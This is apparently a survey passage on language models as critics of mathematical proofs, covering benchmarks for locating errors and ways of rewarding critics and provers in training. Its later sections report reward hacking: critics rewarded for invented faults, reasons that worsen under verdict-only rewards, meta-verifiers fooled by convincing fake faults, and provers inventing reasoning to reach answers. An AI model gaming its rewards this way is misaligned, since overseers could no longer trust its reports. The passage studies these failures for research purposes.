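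Lean's guide recommends additional checks for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. In the strictest check, someone writes the theorem statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks it with the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. A person still has to make sure that the trusted statement is right.

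The readable paper that accompanies a formal proof may contain a false step even though the theorem is true and the formal proof is complete, because the formal proof may take a different route. This is a locality mismatch on the scale of a whole paper. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma or technique from the paper therefore still needs to know where the paper's argument first goes wrong, unless the formal proof covers that lemma too.

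## Language models as critics: verdicts and locations measured

People agree on whether a solution is wrong much more often than on where it first goes wrong. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues trained six annotators on worked examples and had each mark the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step of the first error. Counting neighbouring steps as agreement raised the last figure to 64.3%.

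This affects how we should read critics' scores, because a benchmark compares each answer with a single labelled step. If experts disagree as often as these annotators did, a critic as good as one expert would match another expert's label less than half the time.

### Vague targets and hard ones

Annotators can disagree because the first error is ambiguous, with two defensible choices, or because one annotator overlooked a mistake that is well defined but hard to find.

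When each step of a solution does one small thing that anyone can check, the first error is well defined, and people agree almost perfectly on where it is. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) presented BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 model-written solutions to tasks such as sorting words and tracking objects as they change places. People without special expertise marked the first mistake in four of the five tasks. Their agreement was between 0.979 and 0.998, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

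Experts agree less often on how to label faulty solutions than error-free ones, especially when the problems are hard. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution, consulted up to two more if those three disagreed, and kept the solution only if three experts gave it the same label. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the olympiad-level solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, the first three experts had agreed on 80.1% of the error-free ones but only 47.8% of the faulty ones. For grade-school problems, the figures were 95.9% and 66.7%. This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the hardest cases, so critics would probably score lower on an unfiltered set.

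Location labels also take a lot of expert time. The experts who marked the olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review one, and each solution went through three rounds of review.

For their main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared two independent sets of labels. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, debated all of them. For solutions with both labels, the two sets agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both labels included a step, the steps matched 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which set each label came from.

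### How to score a location

ProcessBench scores a critic by F1, the harmonic mean 2ab ÷ (a + b), where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic names the labelled step and b is the share of error-free solutions it accepts. The critic in the earlier 20-step example names the right step with probability 0.64 and accepts an error-free proof with probability 0.67, so its F1 is 0.65. If naming any step in a faulty proof were enough, a would be 0.86 and F1 would be 0.75.

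The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 97.6% of the valid solutions but named the first error in only 1.3% of the faulty ones. The ordinary average of these numbers is 49.4%, but their harmonic mean (F1) is 2.5%. A critic that rejects nearly everything is just as uninformative. In the physics study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 97.2% of the faulty solutions, more than any other critic, but also 92.2% of the clean ones.

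Random guessing scores 50% on verdicts but far less on locations, where Pandit and colleagues also assume 50%. Their solutions had 9.3 steps on average, so a critic that rejected half of them at random and then picked a random step would pick the right one in only about 5% of the faulty solutions, for an F1 of around 10%. Some critics that scored below 50%, such as Claude Sonnet 4 with an F1 of 39.3%, therefore did much better than chance.

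Wang and colleagues report FaithSieve's exact accuracy over valid and faulty proofs together, so it depends on the share of proofs that are valid. A critic that accepted every proof would score 44% on their olympiad set and 65% on their university set.

A score that also accepts answers within one step of the label is easier to reach by luck. In a ten-step solution, a randomly placed flag hits the labelled step 10% of the time and lands within one step of it 28% of the time. Yeadon and colleagues correct for this with a skill score:

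skill = (L − C) ÷ (1 − C)

where L is the critic's localization score and C is the score expected if it placed the same number of flags at random. Suppose a critic that flags every faulty ten-step solution names the exact step 40% of the time and comes within one step 52% of the time. Its skill is 0.30 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.33 by the exact measure and 0.24 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.33 by the looser one, so the additional hits are what luck would produce.

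The real critics showed the same pattern. When they had no reference answer, their average skill was 0.199 for exact matches and 0.201 for matches within one step. A near miss can still help a person, as it helped the students debugging Tetris, but it is weak evidence that the critic nearly found the error.

### Critics with and without the right answer

Yeadon and colleagues had eight critics, ranging from the fairly small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, read the 237 complete solutions. Each critic reported whether a solution contained an error and, if so, the step of the first one. It did this once without the reference answer, and again with an answer described as known to be correct. The second prompt warned that a solution can reach the right answer through a false step. The averages were:

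| Measure | No reference answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Faulty solutions rejected | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Clean solutions accepted | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Exact localization | 0.261 | 0.379 |

When the prompt described the same answer as an unverified suggestion, balanced accuracy was 0.712 and exact localization 0.291.

Giving critics the certified answer mainly led them to reject more faulty solutions, and only slightly improved their accuracy in locating the first error. Of the 107 faulty solutions, the share in which critics flagged no step fell from 38.3% to 16.5%. The share flagged after the first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%, while the share flagged too early fell from 14.7% to 11.0%. When critics flagged a step, it was the right one 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it. The shift towards later steps may have occurred because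 critics worked backwards from a wrong conclusion, but the experiment does not establish this.

The gain in detection came from solutions whose final answer was wrong. The share of these that critics rejected rose by 29.9 percentage points, and every critic caught at least 85.5% of them. Qwen3-32B's verdicts were close to chance without the answer, but with it the model caught 96.2% of these solutions, nearly matching Fable 5's 98.8%. On the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, the rejection rate changed by −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0), which is not evidence of an improvement and does not establish a decline.

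The earlier rule that only compares answers shows how much a critic can gain this way. It catches 83 of the 107 faulty solutions (77.6%) and accepts all 130 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of (0.776 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.888. That is well above the critics' average of 0.796 with the same answer available, although the rule misses all 24 hidden errors.

Critics localized errors best when they gave a verdict first, then saw the certified answer and could revise the verdict. Their exact localization was 0.418. After seeing the answer, they added an alarm to 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but to only 18.0% of the solutions with hidden errors. They also withdrew some correct alarms on hidden errors, more often than critics who could reconsider without seeing the answer.

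### What happens when the answer is swapped

These comparisons involve different solutions, and errors in solutions with right answers may be harder to find. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution the same and changed only the answer labeled correct in the prompt. They ran this test on seven of the eight critics.

For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the researchers gave critics the solution's own wrong answer as the certified one. The rejection rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. The false answer led critics to pass even solutions whose errors they could locate. In 177 cases, a critic without a reference answer had named the exact first error. Critics passed the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one.

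The researchers also did the reverse with 50 clean solutions, presenting another model's wrong answer as correct. Rejections rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the new rejections, the critic placed the error in a step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion, although no such step was labeled wrong. So a critic's verdict may come from comparing answers even when it names a particular step.

Some of this influence is reasonable, because 45% of all 237 solutions contained an error but only 16% of the 154 with right answers did. A critic that relies on the certificate should therefore assign a lower probability of error when the answers match. But a right answer doesn't make a false equation true, so the lower error rate doesn't justify passing a solution with an error the critic can find.

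The false match also misled stronger critics. Fable 5 rejected 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions without a reference answer and 19.2% with the false match, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. False certificates also occur by accident. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions from the benchmark and judged the official answers to 16 of them to be wrong or physically defective.

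The result for hidden errors is the least certain part of the study. It comes from only 24 solutions, and the lead author decided the label for 16 of them. The people and models who labeled the solutions could see the reference answers, so they could have missed hidden errors for the same reason the critics did. This problem affects the swapped-answer experiment less, because that experiment compares each solution with itself and depends mostly on whether the final answer is right. Disputed labels also explain part of the low localization scores. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step, exact localization without an answer was 0.382 instead of 0.261, though those errors may also have been easier to see.

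These findings are about physics questions, but they suggest a risk for proofs. A proof of a stated theorem always ends with the expected conclusion, so checking one is like checking a solution whose final answer matches the reference answer. If critics react the same way to proofs, they will accept too many bad ones.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Critics do accept many bad proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* tested eleven models on 888 proofs, first by their verdicts alone and then by whether their reports also matched the experts' explanations and error locations. Another language model made the second comparison, and agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Five of the results were:

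| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Requiring matching reasons lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points across all eleven models. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 for verdicts, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slightly ahead when matching reasons were required (65.1 against 64.9).

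The strict critics were the most likely to reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked matching reasons, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which objected rarely. When GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs, it mostly objected to harmless details, and the same kind of objection to an invalid proof produces a correct verdict by accident.

A critic whose complaint does not match the experts' notes may still have found a real error, because the notes give the position of only the first fatal error and the critic may have named a later one. The comparison covers explanations as well as positions, so it differs from exact localization.

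Of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% had faulty reasoning, such as unjustified leaps or circular arguments, and 22% had an incomplete structure. On 31 problems that the models had also tried to prove, better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49).

Hard2Verify separates the verdict from the position more cleanly. Its 200 solutions include 158 faulty ones. Pandit and colleagues had critics label every step, which yields both a verdict and a first error, and also asked for the first error directly. The published averages are enough to work out how often the step labels gave the right position:

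| Critic | Faulty solutions rejected | First error right, from step labels | First error right, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 67.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.7% | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| o3 | 75.9% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 24.1% | 25.9% |

Measured against the same labels, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 faulty solutions. It correctly located the first error in only 107 of those 148 and pointed to the wrong step in the other 41.

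Pandit and colleagues found that the stronger critics scored better when they labelled every step, and suggest that labelling makes them check each step more closely. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. It accepted 81% of the valid solutions when labelling steps and 52% when asked directly for the first error, while its location score barely changed. Asking for the first error may make a critic more likely to treat a solution as wrong.

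Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high also increased its F1 for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote among up to 16 quick readings by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement, as one would expect if the readings made the same mistakes.

### When the label is beyond dispute

Disagreement among experts cannot explain all of the critics' mistakes. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested critics on linear equations of the form ax + b = cx + d, where a program can determine the first wrong step exactly. Some solutions followed the usual route, which for 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 starts by subtracting 2x from both sides. Others took a valid detour, such as first doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. In each group, a third of the solutions were valid, a third had an error that led to a wrong answer, and a third had an error but ended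 with the right answer.

GPT-OSS 20B correctly named the first wrong step, or reported that there was none, for 98.1% of the usual solutions but only 24.1% of those with detours. It rejected 76% of the valid detours and 72% of the faulty ones, so its verdicts on unusual solutions were no better than chance. A test with only faulty solutions would have made it look fairly good at detecting errors. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that such models often mistake the first unfamiliar step for an error.

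Two other small models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning, had the same weakness. Additional training on such solutions and a majority vote over seven answers raised Qwen3-14B's score on the detours from 14.4% to 81.7%. The weakness could still affect how critics judge proofs, because an original argument is likely to contain steps that a critic has rarely seen.

### When the critic only has to find the place

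*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gave critics only faulty solutions, so it measured how well they located errors but not how well they judged whether a solution was wrong. GPT-4o identified the first wrong step in 54.5% of student solutions to grade-school problems and 39.3% of solutions to harder problems. Random choices would have been right 18.3% and 9.5% of the time. Giving GPT-4o a complete reference solution raised its scores to only 63.6% and 43.7%.

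A reference solution is hard to use when it takes a different approach from the student's. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible, then compare the original with the corrected version. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 405B scored 47.9% with this method, 39.5% with the ordinary reference and 24.1% with no reference.

The method lowered Qwen2.5-72B-Math's score on the grade-school problems from 45.0% without a reference to 19.1% with one. The model often left the student's first error in place and added false deductions later so that the solution would still end with the reference answer. In one such case, it could solve the step correctly when it worked on the problem alone. More generally, a model's ability to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it could find the error in someone else's solution.

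Critics tended to place the error much later than it was when a student had misunderstood the question, but showed no such bias for calculation errors. A likely reason is that the algebra after a misreading can be consistent, so the mistake becomes visible only when a later result conflicts with the question.

### Older results and what has changed

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which is older than most of these benchmarks, compared discrimination (judging whether an answer is flawed) with critique (pointing out a particular flaw). On summaries, the models were better at discrimination. The OpenAI researchers concluded that the models could detect some problems that they could not or did not put into words, and the gap did not seem to shrink in larger models.

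The gap depended on the task. Discrimination was also ahead on 3-SAT, where the answer assigns true or false to each variable in a logical formula and a critique has to name a clause that fails. But critique was ahead on adding large numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions. This seems to contradict the rule that anyone who can locate an error also knows the verdict. Critique was probably ahead because the models learned it from wrong answers only, so the task presupposes a flaw. If one of two answers must be wrong, a model can often pick out the wrong one, even if it could not have judged whether either was wrong.

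Specific critiques also helped people. Saunders and colleagues had writers plant a hard-to-detect flaw in a summary. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time when they could see eight model-written critiques, and 27% of the time without them.

A year later, Tyen and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) for only 52.9% of the solutions in BIG-Bench Mistake. Untrained people had agreed almost perfectly on the same simple tasks. Correcting a mistake was much easier when the model was given its location. The researchers gave PaLM 2 the position of the first mistake in its own solution, and it wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. This fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers on the task about moving objects, compared with 20.4% when the position was random, and 23.5% on word sorting, compared with 11.8%.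 A second try from a random position therefore fixed some answers, but using the true position roughly doubled the share fixed.

Knowing the position of an error helped more here than line numbers helped the programming agents that had no bug report. Each step in word sorting does so little that a model told to replace one has few alternatives to consider. In simulations, only about 60–70% of the positions had to be correct for the method to fix more answers than it spoiled on most tasks.

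Critics have improved a great deal since then. In late 2024, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 61.9 on ProcessBench, while o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, reached 87.9. Scores on newer benchmarks are lower mainly because the problems are harder and the solutions come from stronger models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Scores from different years are therefore difficult to compare directly, and a score of 60% in 2026 can represent much more ability than the same score in 2023.

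Researchers now also use the newest models to produce location labels. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to mark the earliest error in solutions to maths problems. To guard against two of the common mistakes above, its instructions tell the model not to count correct reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error, and not to penalise a valid method that differs from the reference. However, the model also receives the reference solution and its final answer, so it may be too lenient with a false step in a solution that ends with the right answer.

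## Training a critic: what a reward for verdicts leaves unchecked

A critic can correctly judge a flawed proof to be wrong by finding the error or by objecting to something harmless. A benchmark that scores both the same makes the critic look better than it is. The effect is worse in training, because rewarding correct verdicts makes the critic more likely to do either.

### Full reward for an invented fault

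Shao and colleagues describe the problem in the first version of their proof critic. Experts gave each training proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The critic listed the proof's faults and predicted the score. If its report had the required format, it earned

score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

The list of faults does not appear in this formula. Suppose an expert gave the proof about n³ − n a score of 0.5. A critic that calls step 5 false and predicts 0.5 receives the full reward of 1, although step 5 is true. A critic that correctly reports that step 2 fails for n = 3, but considers this fatal and predicts 0, receives half as much.

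Some developers still train proof critics on verdicts. *ProofVerifier* (2026) uses a reward for the binary verdict and adds a language model that judges fluency, which helps keep training stable. But a fluent report can describe a fault that does not exist.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewarding a critic for its verdicts affects the reasons it gives. The critics compared two answers to a user's request and chose the better one. The researchers split human experts' reasons into separate points, such as "this answer exceeds the length limit". A language model then checked how many of those points each critic had found. A critic could not get credit for several points with one vague reason.

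After training on verdicts alone, the share of expert points that the critic found fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. On creative writing, which was not part of the training, it fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The critic also made more remarks like "the code has a logical error", which do not locate the error. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking had little effect on the reward, so the model replaced it with easier cues.

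Multiplying the verdict reward by a score for the critic's reasons raised the share of the experts' points that the critic found to 37.2%, though only to 25.3% on creative writing. It also improved verdicts, with the larger of two critics averaging 84.6% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% after verdict-only training. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the critic then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

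These critics judged preferences, which are less clear-cut than false steps in a proof, so the effect may be larger or smaller for proofs. But the experiment shows that a critic's verdicts can improve while its reasons for them get worse.

### A second model that checks the report

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification. Experts rated a sample of the critic's reports, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their ratings. Its instructions set out these rules:

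- 0 if every reported fault is unfounded.
- 0.5 if some reported faults are real and others are not.
- 0.5 if all the reported faults are real, but the report is inaccurately worded or its score does not fit the faults.
- 1 if the report has none of these problems.

The critic's new reward is the score reward multiplied by this rating. For the proof about n³ − n, again with an expert score of 0.5, a meta-verifier that applied the rules correctly would produce these rewards:

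| Critic's report | Predicted score | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 fails for n = 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3 fails for n = 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 5 is false | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 fails, and step 5 is false | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No faults | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The critic now gets no reward for an invented fault. But it can still get full reward by reporting step 3, an inherited error, because the rules require only that the fault be real, not that it be the first.

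The last row shows another limit. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must treat a report of no faults as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors, so only the expert's score lowers the reward for missing a fault.

With the new reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the critic's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's score predictions stayed as accurate. Because the meta-verifier's ratings had also been the training reward, some improvement in them was to be expected, and an independent panel of experts might have found a smaller one.

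### Rewarding matching reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* includes a more direct comparison for proofs. The researchers trained the same model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, with a reward for the verdict alone and with a reward that also depended on its reasons. For the second reward, a meta-verifier compared each report with the experts' notes:

| Report | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict and all the relevant errors, with no significant false alarms | 1 |
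| Right verdict and the first fatal error, but with minor omissions or false alarms | 0.75 |
| Right verdict with poor reasons | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |

A reported error matches only if both the step and the reason agree with the notes. This reward therefore depends partly on location, mainly the location of the first fatal error. The critic also had to name the first error of any kind in a separate field, which the meta-verifier ignored.

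The researchers then added other changes one at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

| Version of the critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for matching reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| + more expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
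| + repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| + eight readings | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding matching reasons raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 percentage points compared with the verdict reward, without lowering acceptance of valid proofs. But the test set had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to fewer than five proofs. The test also scored only verdicts, so it does not show how much the reasons improved.

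The later changes had larger effects. Adding expert labels for difficult proofs, most of them invalid, made the critic reject too many valid proofs. The share it accepted fell to 56.8%, and its F1 returned to the level it had with the verdict reward.

To restore the balance, the researchers had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' suggestions. Stronger models checked the repairs, and the researchers used about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples. Acceptance rose by almost 25 points, while rejection fell by less than three. In this experiment, the mix of valid and invalid training proofs mattered much more than the choice of reward.

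In the final version, the critic reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It accepted 79.4% of valid proofs. If the readings were independent and every valid proof had the same 81.4% chance of passing each one, only about 19% would have passed all eight, so the critic must usually reach the same verdict when it rereads a valid proof. It also repeats some mistakes, since 15% of the invalid proofs passed all eight readings.

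### Critics that report too much

A developer could instead reward a critic for each real fault it finds. If there is no penalty for false alarms, the critic should report everything it suspects. If a real fault earns 1 point and a false alarm loses c points, reporting a suspected fault raises the expected reward when the probability that the fault is real is above c ÷ (1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with c = 3 it is 0.75. A higher penalty therefore prevents more false alarms but makes the critic withhold more real faults.

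*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studied this trade-off with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described them, so the people rating the critic's reports had at least one known bug to look for. OpenAI trained a reward model on the raters' rankings of the reports, then used it to train CriticGPT.

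Reports with more claims were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and imaginary bugs. Versions of the critic that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore added an adjustable search. The critic wrote 28 candidate reports for each program, and the search chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

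Each quoted passage came with a comment, so a larger bonus favoured longer reports. Adjusting the bonus let the researchers choose a balance without retraining the critic, but they did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

The trade-off improved when people worked with CriticGPT. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some of them. Their reports caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and contained fewer invented or trivial ones, though still more than reports people wrote without it.

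More recent code reviewers face the same choice. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated review as a response to AI systems writing more code than people can check. ZenML's summary of that work, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), reports that OpenAI put precision ahead of recall to keep developers' trust. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code, so it can check a possible bug before reporting it. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of precision, because an author may act on a trivial comment or ignore a correct one, and it does not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

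### Paying only for the exact first error

If a critic were rewarded only for naming the labelled first error, most invented faults would receive no reward. In a faulty ten-step proof, a randomly chosen step is the first error 10% of the time, whereas the verdict "invalid" alone is always right. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic this way in *DeepCritic*, with a reward of 1 for naming the labelled step or correctly reporting that a solution had no error, and 0 otherwise.

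Before this stage, the critic had an average F1 of 54.1 on six sets of problems, where it had to locate the error exactly in faulty solutions. Training on 40,700 human-labelled solutions raised the average to 67.1. Training instead on 14,200 automatically labelled solutions raised it to 63.5, but the difference in size between the two training sets makes it hard to tell how much the human labels helped.

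The critic's explanations were also useful, although the reward did not check them. When a much larger model revised its solutions using this feedback, its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 77% to 82%. The explanations may have been useful partly because the critic had been trained earlier to imitate 4,500 detailed critiques.

An exact-location reward still doesn't check the critic's reason for rejecting a step. A critic that rejects step 2 of the proof about n³ − n because "n − 1 might be odd" earns full reward for naming the right step, even though its reason is false. A critic is less likely to guess the right step than the right verdict, but it could learn to pick steps that look suspicious without understanding what is wrong with them.

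Imperfect labels create a different problem. If two neighbouring steps are equally defensible and the label falls on either with probability 0.5, a critic that understands the error earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a random guess among ten steps. This noise weakens the training signal, but the reward still favours finding the error. Accepting steps next to the labelled one would help a critic that understands the error, but it would also reward more lucky guesses.

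Labels with a consistent bias do more harm because the critic learns the bias. Labels based on rollouts tend to place an error too late if the model can recover from it. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling a step as the first error only if every rollout from that step and all later steps failed, and more than half of the rollouts from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded wrong solutions in which no step met this test, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. *OPV* relies on experts instead, and retrains its critic on their new annotations.

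An exact-location reward can also make a critic too lenient. Suppose a critic assigns probability p to a proof being faulty and, if it is faulty, would name the labelled step with probability r. The expected reward is p × r for rejecting the proof and 1 − p for accepting it, so rejecting is better only when p is above 1 ÷ (1 + r). With r = 0.5, this threshold is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a verdict reward. At p = 0.6, the critic's expected reward would be 0.30 for rejecting the proof and 0.40 for accepting it, even though the proof is probably wrong by the critic's own estimate.

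Partial credit reduces this effect. If a correct rejection with the wrong step earns 0.5, the same critic earns 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 by rejecting the proof and should do so. *AdvancedMathBench* gives this kind of partial credit, but a correct rejection that cites an invented fault then still earns half the full reward. A developer has to choose between discouraging invented faults and encouraging the critic to reject proofs when it is unsure where the error is.

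Another option is to train verdicts and locations separately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniVerifier-M1* for a critic that checks whether an image matches its description. They found that a single combined reward improved verdicts only slightly, partly because the critic learned nothing about location when its verdict was wrong.

They also compared two ways of rewarding the critic's account of an error. The critic either drew a box around the faulty part of the image, which a fixed formula compared with the labelled box, or wrote an explanation, which another model judged. One critic's score on a test of verdicts rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with boxes and to 67.0% with explanations. Persuasive writing cannot raise a score computed by a formula, which is a good argument for rewarding locations where the labels are reliable. Unlike a step number, however, a box can earn partial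 credit by overlapping the labelled one.

### Who checks the meta-verifier?

The case for meta-verification depends on reported faults being easier to check than to find. For example, once step 2 of the proof about n³ − n is reported as faulty, a reader can refute it by trying n = 3. Shao and colleagues also report that models need fewer examples to learn meta-verification. Nie and colleagues' results support the argument, since their model judged single proposed errors much better than whole solutions.

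The advantage is smaller for a complaint that a step lacks justification, because no single calculation can settle it. The meta-verifier has to judge how much a reader may take for granted, and GPT-5.5 was too strict on that question.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with people. On 64 school mathematics questions, participants answered 66.3% correctly on their own, 82.5% after comparing two other people's solutions, and 90.6% after also seeing two critiques of those solutions. Part of the gain came from the extra effort, since a vote among critiques that took about the same total effort reached 86.6%. Judging critiques beat that vote by only about three questions.

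The language models tested mostly did not show the same benefit. When given one right and one wrong critique, Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 55.7% of the time. That model is now old and had no special training for the task, but the result shows that checking a critique is not automatically easy for a model.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a model in training may find weaknesses in the model that scores it. A critic scored by a trained meta-verifier could learn to describe imaginary faults convincingly enough to get a high rating. Shao and colleagues eventually trained one model as both critic and meta-verifier, so it may also make the same mathematical mistakes in both roles.

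The meta-verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* is easier to trust because it is given the experts' notes and mainly has to compare two descriptions. But this works only for proofs that experts have already annotated, and the meta-verifier may penalise a critic for finding a real fault that the experts missed.

In their last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced expert labels with automatic ones. The critic evaluated each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. A proof got a low score if enough reports giving that score passed the check, and a score of 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no faults. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments.

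More readings do not help if the critic never notices a certain kind of fault. The meta-verifier then has nothing to check, and a proof with that fault enters the next round of training labelled as correct. To catch such cases, experts would have to keep checking a sample of the proofs in which the critic found no fault on any reading.

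## Training a prover: what each kind of reward teaches it to exploit

A developer who has a critic must still decide how to turn its judgments into a reward for the prover. The table shows how five kinds of reward would score four short solutions if the critic made no mistakes. Each faulty solution has exactly one wrong step.

| Solution | Final answer | Verdict | 0.4 × share of correct steps + 0.6 × verdict | Fraction before the first error | Worst step |
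|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3 of 5 wrong, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 |
| The same, with steps 1 and 2 split into ten | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 0 |
| Step 3 of 5 wrong, right answer | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 |

The second and third solutions contain the same mathematics, but two of the rewards are higher for the one with smaller steps. The fraction before the first error is a hypothetical reward, though an obvious way to reward a prover for getting further before it goes wrong. Provers have exploited versions of the other four in published experiments, mostly by finding weaknesses in the program or model that gave the score.

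### Early comparisons of process and outcome rewards

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers and feedback on steps led to similar rates of wrong answers on grade-school math problems. But they needed feedback on steps, or a trained model that imitated it, to keep faulty reasoning out of solutions with right answers.

A year later Lightman and colleagues trained one scoring model on final answers and another on people's judgments of steps, then used each to choose among a prover's solutions to competition problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the model trained on steps improved performance by about 8%, a gain comparable to that from roughly eight times as much training compute.

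Choosing among finished solutions tests a scoring model less severely than training a prover does, because the prover stays the same and keeps writing the kind of solution the model was trained to score. A prover in training learns to produce whatever the model scores too highly. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of work on reward models, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process rewards are often better for choosing solutions but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and process rewards can lead to severe reward hacking.

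### Paying for the final answer

A final-answer reward depends only on the answer, not on the steps. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this encourages models to guess answers and invent reasoning that leads to them. Zheng and colleagues' count of wrong steps in solutions with right answers shows how often such a reward would be given to solutions with bad reasoning, but not whether training with that reward makes the reasoning worse.

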